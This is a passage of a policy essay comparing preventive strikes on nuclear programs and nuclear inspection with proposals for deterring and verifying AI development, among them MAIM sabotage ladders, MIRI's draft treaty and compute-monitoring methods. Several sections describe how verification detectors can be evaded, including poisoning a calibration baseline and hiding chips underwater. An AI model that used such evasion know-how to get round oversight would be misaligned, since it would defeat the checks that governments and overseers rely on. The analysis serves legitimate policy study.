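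Inspection can also fail to protect a country that submits to it. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program in Iraq, and the United States invaded the same month. RUSI attributes part of Washington's disbelief of that finding to the agency's failure to notice Iraq's secret program in the 1980s. An Iranian official deciding whether to open the tunnels to inspectors can cite attacks on countries that the IAEA was inspecting at the time: Iraq in 1981 and 2003, and now Iran.

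RUSI warns that other governments may draw the same conclusion, and suggests giving safeguarded facilities special protection in international law. It concedes that such a rule would also prohibit force against a truly imminent threat. Its warning about other governments is still a prediction. Arete News reported that the NPT's members ended their 2026 review conference in deadlock, with the dispute over Iran exposing their divisions. But the two previous review conferences also failed, and both took place before the strikes on Iran.

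### The debate over leaving the NPT

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events were. A country whose nuclear sites have been bombed by two nuclear-armed states could easily cite those attacks. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as Iran stays in the treaty, so withdrawal would end the inspectors' right to visit even Bushehr, unless Iran made some other arrangement.

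Iranian lawmakers have been preparing to withdraw from the NPT since the referral. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that they submitted a withdrawal bill on 20 September 2026 to the board that sets parliament's agenda. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) takes its title from a senior member named Qashqavi, who questioned in mid-November what use the treaty was after the attacks. Press TV is state media, so its coverage is better evidence of what the government wants foreigners to hear than of what Iranians want. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) also describes an intense argument among Iran's elite and wider society, even though the American midterm elections seem to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for now.

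Iran's parliament is unlikely to decide alone to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security committee, said that members had drafted and registered several withdrawal bills and would pass them urgently once the country's leaders decided to leave. He said parliament's role would be to provide legal cover, according to Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026). The leaders had not announced such a decision.

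Iran would lose a useful defense if it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As a member, it can say that its program is lawful and that the attackers broke the rules, and Russia and China can defend it in those terms. North Korea, the only country that has announced its withdrawal, did so in January 2003 and tested a bomb less than four years later, so many governments would take an Iranian notice as a declaration that Iran intended to build one. Israel and the United States would then have three months to decide whether to strike again before the withdrawal took effect.

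## What writers on AI conclude: sabotage, treaties backed by force, or inspection first

AI has no equivalent of the NPT or the IAEA. A government that feared another country's AI project could complain to the Security Council, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have vetoes there. Most writers therefore begin with what a frightened government might do alone, and then ask whether a treaty or an inspectorate could give it a better option. They worry most about projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

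### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

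Suppose China learns that an American project is close to building superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of the superintelligence, China is in danger along with everyone else. If they keep control, they might use it to find China's hidden missile launchers and submarines, or to invent a missile defense that makes China's nuclear weapons useless. Either way, China has a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and the United States has the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither has much reason to start such a project, because each should expect the other to wreck it.

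An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully wouldn't help, because nobody could enforce it once the United States had superintelligence. This is Fearon's commitment problem, but the shift in power could be larger than the one nuclear weapons bring.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from the least provocative to the most:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
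| Espionage | Reading developers' internal messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, stealing the model, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data center's cooling or power supply, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or the power plants that serve them |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centers at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

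They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training a large AI system often goes wrong for no obvious reason, so a saboteur could do a lot of damage before anyone suspected an attack. They also doubt that a country could protect its project by burying it. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole effort could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

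A standoff like this could easily turn into a war, so the paper also proposes ways to keep it stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They would build data centers far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They would also agree not to fortify their AI projects, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

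The last measure is inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand it, and that a country would rather admit inspectors than have a rival guess what its facilities were doing. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, examining the code at a facility and reporting only whether anyone there was building a forbidden system. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state could then tolerate more monitoring, because the inspection would reveal less that an enemy could use.

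The paper rejects a voluntary pause, arguing that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". It also rejects the "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024. It says satellites would spot such a project and China would not wait for it to succeed.

### The comparison with Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that September, three months after the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Many of the critics had complained that MAIM lacks the features that made MAD stable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on stopping a project before it is finished, which they call "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They also set MAIM a more modest goal than MAD's, which is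 to hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on something they can verify.

The strikes on Iran were preventive, so "preemption" is a generous word for them, and the original MAIM paper uses the term "preventive sabotage". The difference matters because Hendrycks and Khoja also describe sabotage as self-defense. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, had called the threat to sabotage a rival "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and could count as an act of war.

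Most states read international law to mean that building something dangerous is not an armed attack, whatever the builder intends to do with it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change once national security officials understand what superintelligence would mean, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a government that sabotaged a data center today would have to justify the act under existing law.

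### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a government loses its AI program whether it gives in to a threat of attack or ignores the threat and is then attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope for the best.

A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let V be what the program is worth to the government running it, p the chance that a rival attacks and destroys it, and C any further harm the attack does. Giving in is worth zero. Carrying on is worth (1 − p)V − pC. The threat therefore works only if:

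C > V × (1 − p) / p

If the attack does no further harm, C is zero and the threat fails unless destruction is certain. If sabotage has an 80% chance of ending the project, the further harm must exceed a quarter of the program's value for the threat to work, and at 50% it must exceed the whole value. MAIM assumes that the prize is something like world domination, so even a quarter of its value would be a very large harm.

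Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming methods if rivals made clear which methods would bring the worst attacks. If it fortified its project and refused to talk, it would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the threat's purpose from deterrence in the usual sense to slowing a rival and exposing its plans. Such a threat is still worth having, though the stronger measures would presumably be the ones everybody hoped to avoid.

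David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. He doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis has not seen spying, cyberattacks or even airstrikes halt development in war games about AI, though he says he hasn't seen many games. If the threat of delay doesn't deter a developer, the attacker has to threaten something beyond the AI project, which is much more likely to start a war.

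The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to weigh possible American domination in a few years against possible nuclear war that week. The United States could make the choice harder by fortifying its data centers, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than an uncoordinated version of MAIM, and say it would preserve the chance of winning.

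They also doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, it could probably steal an American model, and it might protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate whatever happened. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their article that the gap between the two countries is what counts, and that six months means little while progress is slow but could mean a great deal once AI systems are doing the research. By the same reasoning, theft can make MAIM work, because a stolen model closes the gap.

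### Where to draw the line, and how to see it

Governments can deter only what they can describe and detect. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. An AI that improves AI by itself may also be much the same system as a commercial product that writes software by itself. Automation increases gradually, so a rival might never see a moment that clearly justified an attack.

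Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work even when its limits are somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be. Governments could start with rough limits and clarify them in talks.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, takes up the harder question of how a government would know that its rival had crossed even a rough line. Chips, computing power and data centers are fairly easy to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to watch. Although the United States had followed Chinese AI closely for years, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Research is also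 spread over many companies and sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it.

A false alarm or a missed breakthrough could be disastrous. Arnold imagines that China buys up chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence and attacks. Or American spies might miss a new design until China already had the finished system. If each government knows that the other could make the first mistake, each has a reason to attack first. Spying could make the standoff worse, though it is meant to steady it, because an agent who can see how far a project has got can usually steal the work as well.

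Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say that it describes any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments that couldn't see each other's progress would be tempted to attack early even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that the paper's inspections and agreed limits would at least reduce the temptation. This is a fair defense if governments can get the inspections, but Abecassis finds the plan for getting them circular. A government is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack when its rival crosses a line, but without inspections it can't tell when that has happened. It could instead threaten other targets until the rival allowed inspections, but the rival would regard that as blackmail.

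Even a working standoff might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better chips and algorithms to reduce the computing power that dangerous systems need, until big data centers no longer matter much. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work.) Meanwhile, companies will improve their security, perhaps with AI that finds and repairs weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, missiles are the only threat left. A rival might then start hiding the data center that a government wants to destroy, and the government might bomb another one by mistake.

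They don't reject deterrence, however. They think it might slow AI for a while, leaving more time to make AI safe, and that it would deserve serious thought if a catastrophe or a rival's victory looked imminent. But they can't say whether deterrence would carry more risk of nuclear war than an open race would.

RAND has since recommended nearly the opposite of MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to discourage conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive war. Both sides can find support in the Cold War. MAIM would leave AI projects exposed, much as the 1972 treaty kept each superpower vulnerable so that neither would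 dare attack. The RAND proposal would help AI projects survive an attack, as submarines did for nuclear missiles, and a country whose weapons can survive a first attack doesn't have to fire them in a panic.

### A treaty backed by airstrikes

Abecassis concludes that governments should draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which they can see. This would also hold back some useful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a similar proposal in Time magazine two years earlier.

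Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training large AI systems, including by governments and militaries. If a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of chips, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky has often had to explain that this did not mean using nuclear weapons. Members would attack with conventional weapons and would not let a threat of nuclear retaliation stop them.

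MAIM's threat protects a balance of power between rivals, each of whom would judge when the other had gone too far. Yudkowsky wants the rivals to enforce one ban together, against everyone. His later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), compares this to ordinary law, whose force people can predict and therefore avoid. He argues that the ban has to cover the whole world because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built in California. He rejects violence by individuals for the same reason, since an attack on one company would leave all the others running.

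Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a secret data center, he thinks the United States and China should tell it to shut the data center down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack. He wants the warning to be blunt because vague ones have failed before. On one account, Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language about Poland in 1939 as a sign that Britain wouldn't fight.

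Yudkowsky concedes that treaties normally bind only the countries that join them, and that threatening those that don't would be extraordinary. He has cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent. One reader who approved of the raid objected that it was unlawful and that no treaty provided for it. Even when people feared that dozens of countries would get nuclear weapons, governments never signed an agreement to bomb anyone who built a reactor. The Security Council's unanimous condemnation of the raid in 1981 supports the objection. Osirak shows that a state can bomb a facility in another country and get away with it, but it doesn't show that a group of states may agree in advance to do so.

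Readers debating the *Time* essay online raised a more practical difference. One noted that neither the raid in Iraq nor the one in Syria had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A third, who put the chance that AI would destroy humanity below 20%, agreed that the plan made sense for someone who put it above 99%, but called it "absolutely insane" at his own estimate. This is the dispute over K in the earlier calculation, since people who are more certain of the disaster see any war as less serious by comparison.

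*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes a gentler position than Yudkowsky. It treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. If leaders understood how dangerous a race was, it argues, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough", and a treaty would not need to authorize airstrikes. This approach depends on rational governments that share this view of the danger, and offers little protection against one that doesn't.

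### What MIRI's draft agreement says

MIRI has since drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would recruit all other countries. Members would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and would approve and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

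The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which is a hundredfold in a little over four years. A system that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would then take 10²², and developers could train it without anyone's approval.

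If one member suspects another, the draft sets deadlines in hours and days:

1. The accused government acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and gives an explanation within five days.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.
3. The Council can call a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
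4. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions are the draft treaty's term for sabotage and force, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. As a last resort, a member may take them against any state or group, inside the treaty or outside it, if there is "credible evidence" that the target is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, name its targets, and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

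That review comes after the attack. The Council can recommend Protective Actions, but a member doesn't have to wait for it to do so. The draft therefore leaves the decision to use force with the government that feels threatened, as in the strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran. The exception for emergencies could also cover nearly every case, because a government that fears superintelligence will seldom think it has time to try visa bans first. An inspection, by contrast, requires consensus on the Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections.

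The draft justifies all this as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that the speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". But if Article 51 doesn't already allow a state to bomb a data center to prevent a future danger, joining the treaty wouldn't make it lawful, because Article 103 makes members' duties under the Charter prevail over any other agreement they sign. Members might argue that they had consented in advance to attacks on their own sites, but that argument wouldn't apply to countries that hadn't joined.

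Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its safety requires. The draft at least gives such a state a procedure to try first, with deadlines short enough that it might be willing to wait. The promise not to retaliate could also keep one strike from becoming a war, if the target is a member and keeps that promise.

Scher and colleagues worry more about breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a dangerous system after deciding to break the rules. Their draft agreement lets countries keep their chips under supervision, so that people can go on using the AI they already have. A government that threw out the inspectors would still have the chips and might need little time to build such a system. If the members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more. Scher and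 colleagues describe their choice as a balance between what would work and what is politically possible, and they don't expect governments to accept even this version soon.

### Inspection first

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, drew a more modest lesson from the bombing of Iran in June 2025, while it was still going on. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* considers the popular idea of an international inspectorate for AI. The inspectorate would need access to the largest data centers to count the chips, check that nobody was smuggling out models and test the systems for safety. It would also need a reputation for sticking to the facts. Brundage wrote that the IAEA arguably had both access and credibility, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling".

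Brundage still supports international inspections. Nearly everyone wants to keep AI from going rogue or helping someone make a biological weapon, so governments might agree on minimum standards and let inspectors check them, which would show each government that its rivals were taking at least basic care. He also thinks the chip industry is easier to watch than the nuclear industry, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. But an inspectorate can't decide what to do about a country that refuses to follow the rules, or about a danger the rules don't cover.

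Inspection of AI would also have trouble with what Brundage calls the last mile. Inspectors in Iran could measure enriched uranium far more easily than they could find out whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, a question on which the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed. AI inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centers, but perhaps not the hundred largest, and they might never notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down research. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having the material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate. The equivalent period for AI might be months or minutes. Brundage says nobody knows yet, and he hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help.

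Iran is a slightly worse test of inspection than he suggests, because by 2025 the IAEA had already lost much of the access it had under the nuclear deal. Brundage thinks it plausible that the crisis would never have happened if the deal had survived. In that case, the political bargain that had given the inspectors their access failed first.

Supporters of MAIM would say that only a threat can sustain such a bargain, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to show little interest in verification until they have a strong reason to. Brundage's essay argues more narrowly that governments would disagree about fewer things if somebody they trusted had already checked the facts, and it offers no rival theory of enforcement.

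### What divides them

The writers disagree partly about what a government should look for. Those who hope to control AI through chips have a fairly visible target, with few suppliers and large, hot buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Those who would let the data centers run and forbid only automated research need to know what is happening inside. Arnold's objections apply most strongly to the second approach, but they also apply to the first, because better algorithms make chips a less reliable guide every year. MIRI's draft would address this by banning research, but enforcing the ban would again require knowing what is happening inside. Officials would interview and keep track of researchers, of whom the leading companies employ roughly 5,000.

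They also disagree about how much warning there would be. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, enough time to disrupt the work. Abecassis finds it plausible that the change would happen too fast for any response. If he is right, a threat tied to automated research is useless, and governments would have to act on thin evidence while the danger was still remote. If there are years, they would have time to inspect and argue first, and most of the case for a quick strike would disappear.

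The deepest division is over whether threats help rivals reach an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the race as a game in which two governments each choose to race or hold back. After allowing for the risks of racing and the chance that victory wouldn't bring domination, they give each government 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. They stress that only the order of these numbers means anything. Suppose that a government also pays a penalty, f, whenever it races. Its points are then:

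| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 − f | 1 − f |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is true only of strict dominance, because with no penalty a government never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. But if the penalty, f, is between 0 and 1, each government does best by copying the other, so they could settle into mutual restraint or into a race, depending on what each expects. If f is more than 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

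Everyone in this debate wants either to raise f or to change what rivals expect. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage does both, and call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather start with agreements, verify them, and punish cheating with penalties such as severe economic sanctions. Wildeford and Delaney argue that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat of sabotage would appear to be giving in to blackmail, a political obstacle that the table leaves out. A threat could therefore make racing less attractive but also make an agreement harder to sign.

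The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such talk could create the race it describes. They cite research that found little public evidence of a comparable Chinese effort at the time, and warn that an American sprint could lead China to start one.

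## How far the nuclear record carries over to AI

A government that bombed a rival's AI project would probably be attacking a far more dangerous country than Iraq or Iran, the countries where Osirak and Natanz were built. Large data centers stand above ground and are easy to hit, but almost every other difference from those nuclear sites makes a strike riskier or less likely to work.

### Nuclear weapons and vetoes

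Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them, but the leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both nuclear-armed. Israel had to prepare for Iranian missiles in 2025, whereas an American attack on a Chinese data center, or the reverse, could end in nuclear war. Even a small chance of that greatly increases K, the cost of a strike.

In an essay for the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, who described the commitment problem, doubts that AI will remove this danger. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy almost all its weapons at the first attempt, using a plan never tested in realistic conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from computer networks. If Fearon is right,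 the case for bombing a rival's AI project is weaker, because superintelligence is less threatening than supporters of MAIM suppose and the strike would be as dangerous as ever. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of being disarmed could still start a war.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider a preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. That fits the nuclear record, in which the attackers already had the weapon they were denying to others.

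The veto also matters more for AI because the United States and China could each use it to protect itself, whereas Iran had to rely on Russia and China. The Security Council would almost certainly not enforce a rule against either the United States or China. It might act against a third country if both feared a secret project there, since they could sponsor a resolution together and only Britain, France or Russia would be left to veto it.

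The nuclear record therefore applies best to AI projects in smaller countries without nuclear weapons, though even there an American company may own the data center.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain the same morning, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain center, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

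Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). AWS divides each region into zones so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attack badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, along with one in Bahrain. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) reports that banking, payment, transport and food-delivery services failed.

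Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026). A month after the earlier attacks, it hit another AWS facility in Bahrain and claimed to have targeted an Oracle site in the Emirates on the same day. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

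Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the attacks on Amazon's data centers. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to highlight the centers' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (The Intercept, 2026). According to Lawfare, Iran argued that the American military used the centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence shows that it did. American rules normally keep military data inside the United States or on military premises, though Just Security suggests the centers could have been running AI for forces in the region.

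On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirates zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline and that the company was still replacing equipment. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy.

The strikes showed that cheap drones can put expensive data centers out of action for more than six months, but the attacks are poor evidence of what would happen if one AI power attacked another's project. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, so its attacks reveal little about whether bombing a data center would start one. Iran was also not trying to enforce a limit on AI, and nobody has reported that it interrupted the training of an advanced system. The Emirates' reaction is more informative, because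 the government is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, much as Iran put Fordow under a mountain.

### What would survive the bombs

Osirak was a single reactor, and Iraq could not replace it once France refused to help. An AI project consists of chips, buildings, the people who use them, and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make the system work, and a developer can copy them to another continent.

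The closest nuclear equivalent to a trained model is Iran's 60% enriched uranium, which also holds a great deal of earlier work in a form that people can move. But Iran can't copy its uranium, so bombs could conceivably destroy the whole stock. An attacker could never be sure of destroying every copy of a model. Amazon's customers lost only what they had stored in one place, and a developer who expected an attack would keep several copies.

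The equipment is harder to replace. Transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026). Advanced chips depend on TSMC, ASML and high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A country that these companies refused to supply would be in roughly the same position as Iraq after 1981.

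Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so an attack that destroyed 100,000 would remove about half of one percent of the total. If the country had other data centers, the developer could move the training to its remaining chips or rent others, as Amazon's customers moved their work. The delay would depend mainly on how many spare chips the country had and how quickly its engineers could get the work running again.

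Bombing chip factories would do more lasting damage. But TSMC supplies nearly everyone's advanced chips, so an attacker would wreck its own supply too, and most of those factories are in Taiwan.

### Finding a data center and knowing what it does

Satellites can find big data centers by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, a computer program recognized every data center above that size in satellite images and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container.

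Sales records help, but they leave gaps. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. They think a government would find it difficult to hide 100,000 chips, but they can't rule it out.

A hidden site would also need a hidden source of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on an aircraft carrier. It also reports that the work chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, work that needs 10 megawatts today would need one megawatt in about five years, well below what satellites reliably find. Some states might put the chips under the sea. *Verifying International Agreements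 on AI* (2025) says inspectors would struggle to find underwater sites, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that nobody had seriously studied how to detect them.

Even when a data center isn't hidden, it may be hard to tell whether it is being used to train a forbidden AI system. Inspectors can swab an enrichment plant and measure how far its operators have enriched the uranium. But a data center's operators can use the same AI chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden system in the afternoon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

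Finer measurements can do better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work, including a language model answering requests and the chip sitting idle, without any examples of AI training, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 bursts of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

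The method works only if the operator runs nothing but permitted work while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the detector will treat training as permitted. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold was enough to make one kind of disguised training undetectable. The IAEA's accounts in Iran likewise depended on inspectors having once measured the stock properly. Kimpson also tested the method on only one chip and a small model, against an operator who didn't adjust the disguises to beat the detector.

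Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would check what enters and leaves the building instead. Devices on every outside cable would compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data passing through. Inspectors would keep the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors would choose records at random, and a secure facility would rerun the work to see whether it matched. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks catch at least one with probability:

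1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks catch the operator about 96% of the time. The inspectors see only the fingerprints, which reduces the risk that inspection will help a rival steal or attack the project. Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would make the results of secret training hard to send out of the building, though it would not stop the training itself.

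Both methods need access to a known site, so neither would find a hidden one, just as the IAEA's visits to Tuwaitha did not expose Iraq's secret program.

### How much warning there would be

Iran's breakout time fell from about a year under the 2015 deal to a month or less by 2025. A similar estimate is possible for AI if the forbidden step is a large training run.

MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ calculations, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list set it at 10²⁷. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best. Suppose it manages 40% of that in practice. The rough times are then:

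| Chips (H100s) | Could outsiders find the site? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very probably | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Often not | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | Hardly ever | 9½ months | 790 years |

The lower limit is difficult to enforce against a site with 1,000 chips, because satellites would probably miss it and it could reach the limit in a month. But breaking that limit would not produce superintelligence. MIRI set it far below what leading developers already use, partly to leave a margin. The higher limit allows years to find a small site but much less time to respond to a large one. Better training methods would shorten all these times. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI's draft cites, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today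 will take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

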